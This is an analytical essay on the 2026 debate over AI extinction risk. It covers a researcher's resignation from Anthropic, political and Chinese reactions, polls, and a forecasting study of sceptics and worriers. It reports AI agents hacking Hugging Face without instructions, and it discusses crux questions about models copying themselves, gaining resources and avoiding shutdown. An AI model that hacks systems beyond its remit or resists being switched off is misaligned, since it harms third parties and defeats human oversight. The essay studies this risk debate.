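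Critics also questioned how much Coxon could know about Anthropic. Jordan Schachtel, a journalist, argued from a conference photograph taken in July that Coxon had worked there for less than two months. Coxon told Axios it was four months, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He gave up his stock on either account, because employees must stay for six months before they own any of it, but Schachtel's account would mean he had seen even less of the company.

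The evidence that he had help is stronger. On Fox News, Bret Baier asked him whether he had worked with any third parties on going public, and he answered, "Not at all." Yet he told the *Hindustan Times* that after deciding to leave he had sought advice from friends and members of the AI safety community, who quickly amplified his posts. He had also given the *Wall Street Journal* the story in advance. His answer to Baier may be literally true if he didn't count getting advice as working together, but it left out something viewers would have wanted to know.

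Lambert (2026), who writes about AI models, suspects in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that Coxon told advocacy groups of his plan and asked them to spread the word. Lambert considers this normal practice and calls it "opportunistic media coordination".

Coordination may explain the first few reposts, but it is a poor explanation for how the post reached an audience of more than 100 million overnight. Researchers had been resigning with similar warnings for years, and advocates had presumably wanted those warnings to spread too. Lambert thinks the audience had changed. By September many people outside the industry had heard about the attack on Hugging Face and about OpenAI's claimed breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem in the mathematics of fluids. He also thinks nobody involved, including Coxon, knew how far the post would spread.

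Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, had at first taken the story at face value. A week after the resignation, he described Coxon as a "long-time AGI doomer" who had entered the big AI companies and then chosen his moment to speak out. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can. Goertzel, an AI researcher himself, accepted that Coxon's fears seemed heartfelt.

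Coxon's history only partly fits this account. He read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about the danger from AI, while still at school. But a former colleague at OpenAI remembered him as a "normal researcher" with typical concerns, and a friend tried and failed to talk him out of working on pretraining (the first stage of training a model). That would be odd for someone who had joined to raise the alarm.

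Goertzel's point still matters whether or not Coxon is sincere. If Coxon already feared AI before he joined OpenAI, his fear is weaker evidence that something inside the companies is alarming than the fear of a researcher who arrived as a sceptic and left frightened would be.

Critics could have found a better objection in Coxon's own interview with Axios. He said he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals. He was worried about where the industry was heading and feared that pressure to move quickly could make teams skip steps. That worry is reasonable, but an example would have been much better support for the statement that neither company "is acting responsibly".

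### Rejecting the forecast without attacking the man

Lambert disagreed with Coxon and Hubinger about extinction, but he defended Coxon's good faith in the same article. He thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing. But he thinks people should debate the chance of AI-caused disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and that dismissing them because they haven't happened yet is harmful.

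His main objection is to researchers who expect recursive self-improvement to make AI superhuman at everything relevant. He thinks they neglect the people who have to build the models and decide who gets the computers. Models are also very uneven, with superhuman ability in some mathematics but serious weaknesses in intuition and creativity. He expects AI to improve research with diminishing returns, which he calls "lossy self-improvement".

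But even Lambert made an argument about the speakers. He wrote that many employees of the leading laboratories, especially Anthropic, are out of touch and work with a "religious energy" that distorts their forecasts. Unlike asking who paid for Coxon's scholarship, this explains how honest people could get the answer wrong. Readers can also check it by comparing the employees' past forecasts with what happened. Lambert himself says the early believers in this kind of AI have been right about its capabilities "again and again". That record is a reason to take their next forecast seriously, though it doesn't show that they are right about extinction.

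### From the laboratories to Beijing and Washington

The heads of the laboratories replied to the substance. Amodei set out his reasons for slowing down on 12 September, and Altman agreed that weekend. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quotes him as saying that no competitive pressure on America "should justify recklessness", and that the companies would need the government's help with international coordination. Their motives are open to question, as the argument about marketing showed, but they gave reasons that others could examine.

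The Chinese government objected before Trump did. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) appeared at 16:43 on Monday 14 September, before dawn in Washington. It quoted foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as saying that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" served no one's interest.

Guo had some reason to see confrontation in the proposal. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) presents his remarks as a response to Amodei's wish to limit China's capabilities, and NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* notes that Amodei wanted tighter controls on exports of AI technology to China. A government is unlikely to welcome a safety plan that is also meant to keep its country behind.

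Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* quotes an editorial in the state-backed *Global Times* claiming that the essay's "true agenda" was to hold back China and preserve an American monopoly. But the editorial also argued that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI, which makes sense only if the risk is real. China's internet regulator had meanwhile issued an updated safety framework that stresses the need to monitor whether AI could escape human control. Chinese officials were therefore objecting to a slowdown on American terms, and had not called the risk imaginary.

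On Monday Trump posted that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX", and that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* quotes him comparing the warnings with the investigation into Russia's role in the 2016 election and with his two impeachments. He also accused Democrats of stoking the panic. Basu (2026) observed in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump was applying a decade-old partisan vocabulary to a complicated debate. Trump's ally David Sacks and Sacks's podcast co-hosts had already suggested that the warnings were a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season.

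Most of this is about the people giving the warnings, but it includes a few arguments as well as insults. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. He meant to criticise their business sense, but the point works better as evidence that they are sincere, because people seldom ask for something that will ruin them unless they have a strong reason. It also contradicts the charge that the companies want regulation to crush their rivals, since the same rules can't both ruin the big companies and entrench them.

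He also said that China was the only one happy about the backlash, although its foreign ministry had spent the morning complaining about the calls to slow down. Still, China could gain from a slowdown that only American companies observed. This is an argument about the proposal, and supporters have to answer it by explaining how to bring China into an agreement or how the United States would keep enough of its lead.

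Trump said his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. If it had, there was something to stop, and the disagreement is over who should stop it.

Trump also telephoned Huang during an on-stage interview at a technology summit in Los Angeles, and Huang put him on speakerphone. Financial Express's *'Fear plays into China's hands'* (2026) quotes the president telling the audience that "the robots will not be taking over". Huang agreed that there was too much alarm. But he had said he admired Coxon's courage, even though he doubted Coxon's claims about the future and thought predictions of Armageddon were irresponsible. Huang sells the chips that a slowdown would leave unsold, yet among the powerful critics he came closest to arguing only with Coxon's claims and not with Coxon.

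### What Americans told pollsters

AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, less than two weeks after Trump's posts. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% at about the right speed and 8% too slowly. About three-quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans.

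That gap of about 25 points is much too large to be sampling error. If about 700 respondents belonged to each party, the margin of error on the difference would be about 5 points, or a little more after weighting. But the gap is between a large majority in one party and an even split among Republicans, who as a group had not concluded that the worry was a hoax.

A person can think AI is moving too fast without fearing extinction. A Minnesota truck driver interviewed by the Associated Press was most worried about losing his job to self-driving lorries. A Utah teacher was worried about children. Many people also dislike the data centres. In an August Heatmap survey cited by The New Republic, 75% opposed having them built in their own communities.

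A Reuters/Ipsos poll in October 2026 came closer to the question of extinction. It found that 62% of voters saw AI as a possible risk to humankind, little changed from August 2025 despite a summer of runaway agents and a week in which extinction led the news. However, because the risk only had to be "possible", the figure can't show whether people who already saw one had become more worried.

### Why these polls don't make a trend

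Several pollsters asked about the pace of AI in the year before the AP-NORC poll. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reported a Fox News survey of registered voters. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) followed. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported a poll by the Economist and YouGov.

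| Pollster | Date | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, reported by Balara | December 2025 | A careful approach, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | Careful 8 in 10, rapid 2 in 10 |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026 | Whether AI is advancing too quickly | Too quickly 63%, about right 19%, too slowly 2%, not sure 16% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | March 2026 | Whether AI is moving faster than people expected | Faster 51%, as expected 38%, not as fast 8% |
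| Economist/YouGov, reported by Tech Newsday | May 2026 | Whether AI is moving too fast | Too fast 71% |
| AP-NORC, reported by the Los Angeles Times | 24–28 September 2026 | Whether AI is developing too fast | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |

The pollsters asked different questions, so their results don't show that concern collapsed over the winter, recovered by May and then fell again after Trump's posts. Quinnipiac asked about people's expectations, and a person can be both surprised and delighted by AI's speed. Fox offered only two choices, and mentioned China in one of them.

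Even the two questions that look nearly identical are hard to compare, because Pew recorded 16% of respondents as not sure, while AP-NORC's three answers account for 99% of its sample. The published share answering "too fast" rose only from 63% in February to 64% in September. Among people who gave a definite answer, it appears to have fallen from 75% (63 out of 84) to 65% (64 out of 99). A reader could therefore conclude either that the September dispute changed nothing or that it reassured people, depending entirely on how they treat the undecided.

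Questions about the parties produce an even larger discrepancy. Fox News (2026) asked 1,001 registered voters in April which party would handle AI better, and 84% of Republicans chose their own. In September, AP-NORC found that only about half of Republicans did. The gap probably reflects the answer options more than a change of opinion over five months. Fox's published answers for the two parties add up to 97%, so almost everyone picked one, whereas AP-NORC's respondents could say that they trusted both parties equally or neither. Republicans with a mild preference for their party could therefore be counted as choosing it in the first poll but not in the second.

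A pollster has to repeat its own question to detect a trend. Gallup (2026) did so with Bentley University and found that attitudes to AI cooled in 2026, particularly among young adults, after improving for two years. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives results by party for the same core questions, asked of 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July. Both rounds came before Coxon resigned, so they would make a good baseline for a third.

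### Have the leaders split further than the voters?

Political leaders are probably more divided over AI risk than voters are, though leaders' speeches and voters' survey answers can't be measured on a common scale. Trump calls the danger a hoax, while The Indian Express' *‘A sick conspiracy’* (2026) reports that many Democratic politicians support stronger rules. Democratic and Republican voters agree on a good deal. In an AP-NORC poll taken after Trump said he was the only guardrail the country needed, about 8 in 10 adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

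Voters also seem to agree more about examining AI than about slowing it down. In a University of Maryland survey, 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats backed government certification of AI, a small gap in the opposite direction from the one on speed. The surveys also differ in timing and wording, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that a request to check AI systems can win support from many people who would hesitate to call for a slowdown, provided they recognise it as a request for a check.

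Republican and Democratic voters differ more over what they would give up. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to rate economic growth and competition with China as highly important, while Democrats put more weight on the environment. Someone who cares a lot about beating China can agree with a Democrat about the danger and still oppose slowing down. The 25-point gap may therefore reflect different priorities as much as different beliefs about AI.

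Politicians haven't divided neatly by party either. Vice President Vance told reporters that he felt a "bit weird" about companies "begging the government to regulate them", but the House speaker, Mike Johnson, expected Trump to meet AI executives to discuss their responsibility for safety. Two days after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the July attack, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in the House, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced an amended version of the FRONTIER Act on the same day.

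The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* treats those bills as part of a premeditated campaign. It reports that Anthropic ranks second among contributors to Lieu's 2025–26 campaign and first among Obernolte's. It also traces money from Anthropic through Public First to Jobs and Democracy PAC. These donations are a good reason to ask what Anthropic wants from Congress, but they don't show whether the company changed anyone's mind or gave to politicians who already agreed with it.

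Much of the rest of the Stanford Review's evidence concerns personal connections. For example, it notes that one organiser of the employees' open letter had kept an account on an effective altruist forum since 2015 and had spoken at a conference in 2016. The article establishes that many advocates belong to the same network and seized on the events of the summer. But the network didn't cause OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. Thayer's theory of an operation on behalf of the Democrats also doesn't easily explain why a company would fund a Republican as well as a Democrat. On the other side, the fund that Marc Andreessen helped to set up spends money against supporters of regulation.

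### Whether Trump's word moves Republicans

An elite cue is a signal from a prominent figure to followers about which side to take. In experiments on welfare policy published in 2003, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen found that students tended to support whatever policy they were told their party supported, even when it was far more generous or far stricter than they would normally have liked.

Trump's posts were about as clear a cue as a politician can give, yet half of Republicans still said that AI was moving too fast. The cue may have failed, or perhaps 60% would have said so a fortnight earlier and the posts persuaded a sixth of them to change their answer. A single poll is consistent with both explanations. Democrats may have reacted too, since voters who dislike Trump can take his dismissal of a danger as a reason to worry about it. The posts could therefore have widened the partisan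 gap without moving any Republicans.

The effect is probably fairly weak for now, because voters don't yet look to their party on AI. About 4 in 10 Americans trust neither party on it, and 67% disapprove of how Trump is handling it. People also have other sources of information, including their own jobs and, in some towns, a nearby data centre. But hardly anyone can observe loss of control directly, so most people have to rely on someone else's word about it. A cue could therefore have more influence there than on the general question of speed.

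An experiment could separate the effect of the evidence from that of the speaker. Researchers could describe the attack on Hugging Face to a random half of participants. Within each half, they could attribute the same call for outside testing to Amodei, Steve Bannon or nobody. If the description changed people's answers and the names made little difference, participants would be responding to the evidence. If Republicans accepted the proposal from Bannon but rejected it from Amodei, they would be responding to the speaker.

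The study would need a large sample. With 500 Republicans hearing the proposal from Bannon and 500 hearing it from Amodei, the margin of error on the difference would be about 6 points, so the study could easily miss a small effect. It would also need to ask separately about testing, a slowdown and extinction, since the speaker's name may have no effect on one answer and a considerable effect on another.

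## What happened when concerned and sceptical forecasters worked together

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people, half of them worried about AI risk and half sceptical of it, to study the subject for eight weeks. At the end, the typical worried participant still thought an AI catastrophe was more than 150 times as likely as the typical sceptic did.

### From a tournament to a collaboration

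The institute had tried something similar the year before. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, brought specialists together with superforecasters, people with no special training in AI who are unusually good at predicting events. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The two groups worked together and had incentives to share persuasive arguments, but neither persuaded the other much.

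Some readers of the results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly considered the case for AI risk, and others that the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested these suspicions with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Their report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, was published in March 2024, and a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

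The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had all put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, and the institute expected each of them to give a probability above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that paid for the project, recommended many of them.

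Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, usually with a moderator. Each had to summarise the other's view and then look for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. Participants also argued on an online forum. The sceptics read essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. They spent a median of 80 hours, compared with 31 for the concerned group.

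The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This included extinction and any collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A permanent AI takeover would not count if most people still lived in reasonable comfort.

| Group | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
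| Sceptics, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so it isn't clear that they moved towards the concerned group.

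Argument was probably not the main cause of even the concerned group's shift. Six of its members lowered their forecasts, and three of them said one reason was how governments and the public had responded to AI risk. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, partly because of a change in public attitudes "culminating in a public statement by most of the leading figures", presumably the Statement on AI Risk. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose, one had moved some probability to an AI takeover that fell outside the definition, and one gave no reason. GPT-4 had only just come out, and the project had no comparison group that made forecasts without the discussions, so nobody can tell how many of these people would have changed their minds anyway.

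Opponents in other fields often fail to change each other's minds too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated. Scholars can run experiments together, whereas the forecasters had only arguments, and most of their disagreements were about events decades away.

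### Four explanations for the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible reasons why the two groups disagreed.

| Possible reason | Finding |
|---|---|
| They hadn't engaged with or understood each other's arguments | Moderate evidence against |
| They expected different things to happen by 2030 | Explains only a small part of the gap |
| They expected different things to happen in the longer term | Substantial evidence for, especially about timing |
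| They reasoned differently about the world in general | Appears to be true, but the project didn't test it directly |

Most of the evidence on how well the two groups understood each other comes from a survey at the end, which asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants' account of the sceptical case closely matched the sceptics' own. Both accounts included the points that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard and that the arguments for AI risk are mostly theoretical. The sceptics summarised the concerned case equally well, including the difficulty of alignment and the pressure on companies to be careless.

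People can summarise an argument accurately without appreciating why others find it convincing. Some participants still complained that the other group misunderstood them, and three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group. Rosenberg and colleagues call the evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" is more accurate, given the type of survey and its 22 participants.

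### How much a crux is worth

If two people disagree about 2100 because they expect different things in the next few years, they can wait and see who is right. The participants and the institute's staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them questions that would be answered by 2030. Participants then made ten-minute forecasts on the 33 most promising and spent about an hour on each of four questions.

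To rank these questions, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated each one's value of information, meaning how much a person expects the answer to reduce their uncertainty about catastrophe. In one of their examples, a concerned participant puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. An event with a 20% chance of happening would lower that forecast to 6.2%. If the event doesn't happen, the forecast rises to 29.7%. The two possible forecasts have to average out to the present one:

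0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

If they averaged out to something lower, the participant would already have a reason to lower the forecast today.

The next step is to measure how uncertain each forecast is. A standard measure is entropy, which is zero when a person is certain either way and highest at 50%. For a forecast *p* it is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*).

With base-10 logarithms, which reproduce the values that the institute published, the example works out as follows:

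- Before the answer is known, *H*(25%) = 0.2442.
- If the event happens, *H*(6.2%) = 0.1009.
- If it doesn't, *H*(29.7%) = 0.2642.
- The expected uncertainty afterwards is 0.2 × 0.1009 + 0.8 × 0.2642 = 0.2315.

The value of the question is 0.2442 minus 0.2315, or 0.0127. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all 0.2442, so this crux is worth about 5.2% as much as knowing the outcome.

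A question scores well only if the person is unsure of the answer and the answer would change their forecast. Even a question about a dramatic event has no value if the forecast would be the same either way. The Forecasting Research Institute's online repository, *adversarial-collab*, contains the participants' forecasts and the analysis code, so anyone can check the rankings.

The example is typical of the best questions the participants found. For each person's most valuable question, Rosenberg and colleagues found a median value of 5.3% of a crystal ball in the concerned group and 9.5% in the sceptical group. Those figures probably overstate the questions' value a little, because taking the highest of more than 30 hurried forecasts also selects for errors that happened to raise the value.

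Several popular topics had no value for the median person in either group. One was whether American economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030. Another was whether researchers would publish at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI models pursuing instrumental goals, such as gaining resources, that help with almost any other aim. Both groups thought this tendency was important to the risk, but some participants expected such examples to be easy to produce, so they would learn little from seeing them published.

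### Why the best shared crux closes so little of the gap

A question can be valuable to both sides without bringing their views closer together. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also calculated how much each answer would be expected to narrow the gap between the sceptic and the concerned participant in all 121 possible pairs.

The best question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise effective strategies for copying themselves without human help, acquire resources effectively, and avoid being switched off "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Counting both a quick and a longer version, this question was the best shared crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, compared with only seven for the runner-up.

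It was expected to close about 5% of the gap for the typical pair. The institute gave that pair the aliases Blake and Yael, and their forecasts show why.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that evaluators find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
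| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

If the evaluators find the abilities, Yael becomes much more worried while Blake's forecast hardly changes, so the gap widens to 30.3 points. If they find nothing, Yael becomes less worried and the gap narrows to 19.2 points. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the pair's views into a 22.2% chance of a positive finding. The expected gap is about 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points, one point less than before. On the logarithmic scale they use for the ranking, the reduction is 5.35%.

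Blake is less responsive than most sceptics. The median sceptic would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1% after a positive finding, but saw only a 1% chance of one. A sceptic whose forecast is 0.1% can give such a finding at most a 10% chance, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

The concerned participants also disagreed among themselves about what a positive finding would mean. Some thought it would show that dangerous AI was closer. Others thought it would be mildly reassuring, because it would mean that evaluators could catch the problem and governments might then respond.

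The crux therefore narrows the disagreement mainly if nothing alarming is found, and even then most of the gap remains. The calculation covers one question at a time, so it does not show that evidence is useless in this dispute, though critics of AI forecasting could read it that way. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask what people would think if several cruxes came out the same way. Five alarming findings might raise a sceptic's estimate of the risk a lot, though not five times as much as one would, because the findings would tend to occur together.

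### Whose change of mind would count

For each group, the most valuable question that would resolve by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, would halve their estimates of the chance of catastrophe. If they did, the median concerned forecast would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic's forecast would not change. One sceptic explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so their change of mind might not be a reason to follow them.

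The sceptics wanted to know whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would, in 2030, put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. If so, the median sceptic's own estimate would rise to 1%. The result would also matter somewhat to the concerned group, so the concerned participants gave more weight to the sceptics' experts than the sceptics gave to the concerned group's experts.

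If people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably seen something that would change yours. Rosenberg and colleagues think this explanation is more likely than people following their own side, which is how the pattern looks at first, as with Trump's posts and Republican voters. But the two groups still recognise different authorities, so a question can't settle much between them if its answer comes from only one side's experts. The question about alignment researchers was expected to widen the gap by about 10%.

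The groups also trusted different kinds of argument. A concerned participant with the alias Teshi said the sceptics multiplied the chances of everything that must go wrong for humanity to go extinct, while the concerned group multiplied the chances of everything that must go right for it to survive. The dispute over Yudkowsky and Soares's book involved the same difference. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was that AI would kill a species that had lasted for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was that people would go on living safely beside something more intelligent than themselves.

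No forecasting question tested these habits of thought. Rosenberg and colleagues don't know where the habits come from, but mention professional training, personality and social incentives as possible sources.

The two groups disagreed deeply about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any single year before 2070, far faster than it ever has. The concerned group's median probability was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, and every sceptic gave a lower figure than every concerned participant. But they did not split by group over what such growth would mean. Ten of the 22 participants thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely and four saw no difference. Some took explosive growth as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, while others took it as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

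### Agreement over a thousand years

A participant suggested asking about worse and milder outcomes over a much longer period, and the two groups had more in common than their headline figures suggest. Both expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group.

They also gave similar chances of severe harm over the next thousand years. Severe harm here included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and average life satisfaction falling below 4 out of 10.

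| When AI first causes severe harm | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |

The last row implies that the sceptics saw a 30% chance of severe harm and the concerned group a 40% chance. (Each figure is a separate median, so the sceptics' column adds up to more than 100%.) The concerned group expected any such harm to come this century, while the sceptics spread the probability over the whole millennium. The median date given for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom said it would never happen.

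The sceptics gave several reasons for the delay. Some important tasks may need people long after AI can do most mental work, as has happened with self-driving cars. Physical skills may take longer to develop than mental ones. Powerful AI may also be developed but not widely used, because of its cost or because people decide against it. The median sceptic put the probability of that outcome by 2100 at 20%, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

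The agreement deserves limited weight, because nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over a thousand years and the two groups reached similar totals by different routes. The sceptics' figure for this century is more useful. They put the chance of existential catastrophe at around 0.1%, but they also saw a 7.6% chance that AI would cause severe harm before 2100, so "sceptic" poorly describes their attitude to AI risk as a whole.

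Widening the definition doesn't remove the disagreement about this century, though. The concerned forecasters gave a median probability of 32% that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the sceptical forecasters gave a median of 1%.

### Sceptics who still found the risk too high

According to Rosenberg and colleagues, many sceptics considered their own forecasts worryingly high. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another was also concerned about AI and so objected to the groups' names. A third thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity in the same way as to a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

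When sceptics listed the best arguments for concern in the final survey, they mentioned the need for caution about unlikely but extremely dangerous outcomes much more often than the concerned group did. This argument seems to have impressed sceptics more than the concerned group, who expected disaster and perhaps felt they didn't need it.

This is some of the best evidence that a person can reject the forecast and still support a precautionary review, but the institute did not ask the sceptics to vote on a review, and the quotations come from a few of them. If the forecast is low, the case for a review also depends on the size of the harm. In the invented example of a developer deciding whether to release a system, a 0.12% chance of danger would justify the review only if the loss were about four times as large as first assumed.

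The forecasts about particular policies are less encouraging for supporters of review. The median person in each group would not change their estimate of the risk of catastrophe if the United States required developers to test AI systems before deployment. They may still have thought testing would help. Most participants seem to have answered by imagining a world in which such a law had passed, and a government might pass it because something alarming had happened. The benefit of the tests could then offset the bad news that led to the law.

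A pause would change the two groups' forecasts by very different amounts. The median concerned forecast would be 9% if governments enforced an international halt to AI research for at least six months, and about 22% if they didn't. For the sceptics, the figures would be 0.09% and 0.10%. A sceptic with those numbers has little reason to support a pause, but more reason to want AI systems evaluated, since a finding of dangerous abilities would raise that forecast to 1%.

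### How far to trust the result

Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants who disagreed strongly but could discuss their differences politely. The median forecasts therefore can't represent the views of experts, superforecasters or the public, and angrier people might have understood each other less well. The sceptics also spent more than twice as many hours on the project as the concerned group, so the study tested the concerned group's willingness to listen less thoroughly.

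Most of the concerned participants came through one network, which included the funder, Open Philanthropy. Its staff recommended some of the sceptics' reading, and its researchers were to supply the panel for judging whether AI had caused a catastrophe. Open Philanthropy takes AI risk seriously, so it had an interest in seeing the sceptics persuaded. That interest is a weak reason to doubt the main finding, because the sceptics weren't persuaded and the institute published that result. However, concerned people from outside the network might have made different arguments.

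Some of the forecasts were also unstable. One question asked about two incidents in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people by 2030. After ten minutes' thought, the concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe in that case was 37%. When they considered a version of the question for about an hour, their median was 17%, lower than their forecast without any such incidents. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Several concerned participants had expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but lowered them when policymakers began to pay attention.

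CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, raises a broader objection in *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*. It argues that uncertainty about AI comes mainly from ignorance rather than chance, so a single probability may be the wrong way to express it. If a die has a star on one side and might have stars on three others, the chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. Reporting both numbers shows how much the person doesn't know. A single estimate, such as a sceptic's 0.12% or a concerned participant's 20%, doesn't show this, and some of the gap between the two may reflect different ways of turning ignorance into a number.

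### The cruxes in 2026

The participants made their forecasts when GPT-4 was new, and AI has since advanced faster than many of them expected. In the earlier tournament, experts predicted that an AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters predicted 2035. Both dates look late now that AI is solving open research problems. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary source, a follow-up in September 2025 found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that AI later achieved.

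Concerned forecasters can fairly point out that people who underestimated how fast AI capabilities would advance may also be underestimating the danger. But the sceptics had said in advance that progress of this kind would hardly affect their view. They gave a 20% chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, twice the concerned group's figure, and said this would raise their median forecast of catastrophe only from 0.10% to 0.12%. If OpenAI's mathematical results of October 2026 meet the terms of that question, a sceptic could consistently accept them and remain sceptical.

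The runaway agents of 2026 are more relevant, but they don't meet the terms of the best shared crux. To meet them, an evaluator would have to conclude that models can acquire resources, copy themselves and keep running, and resist a determined effort to switch them off. The agents that attacked Hugging Face gained access to other people's computers, which is arguably a way of acquiring resources, but the known accounts don't establish that they had the other two abilities.

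The third ability is also open to interpretation. A model that rents several servers and restarts itself on one when someone shuts down another has in a sense avoided being switched off, but breaking into well-protected private computing centres and surviving there would be much harder. One sceptic, with the alias James, warned that models might pass in a very weak form. If evaluators announce a positive finding before 2031, the two groups could easily disagree about whether it was what they had in mind.

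Recent events come closer to meeting another crux: whether a developer would try to disable or destroy one of its own AI systems, built at a cost of at least $10 million, after the system showed "power-seeking behavior". This behaviour includes hacking without instructions, which OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. OpenAI later withdrew its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, though a strict judge might not count that as disabling a system.

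In 2023 the sceptics gave this a 5% chance and the concerned group gave it 30%. If the answer is yes, the concerned group's forecast was more accurate. But the median sceptic put the chance of catastrophe in that case at only 0.20%, compared with 0.12% if it didn't happen.

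## Ways to structure a disagreement about whether a review is warranted

Eight weeks of discussion barely changed the forecasters' beliefs, but people can agree on a review even when their forecasts differ. In the hypothetical example of a developer with a new system, anyone who puts the chance of danger between about 0.5% and 7.5% should want a review. Researchers and companies have suggested several ways to help people notice such agreement or identify exactly where they disagree.

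| Method | What it tries to prevent | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risk apart from its politics | People answer a claim about danger with a claim about motives | None. Untested |
| Stop sorting people into camps | People reject a proposal because of who else supports it | Examples of people trying it, but almost no tests |
| Map the arguments | People argue without knowing which premise divides them | The maps are fairly faithful. Nobody has tested whether they help |
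| Write a joint statement | Opponents overlook what they agree on | Examples only. Untested |
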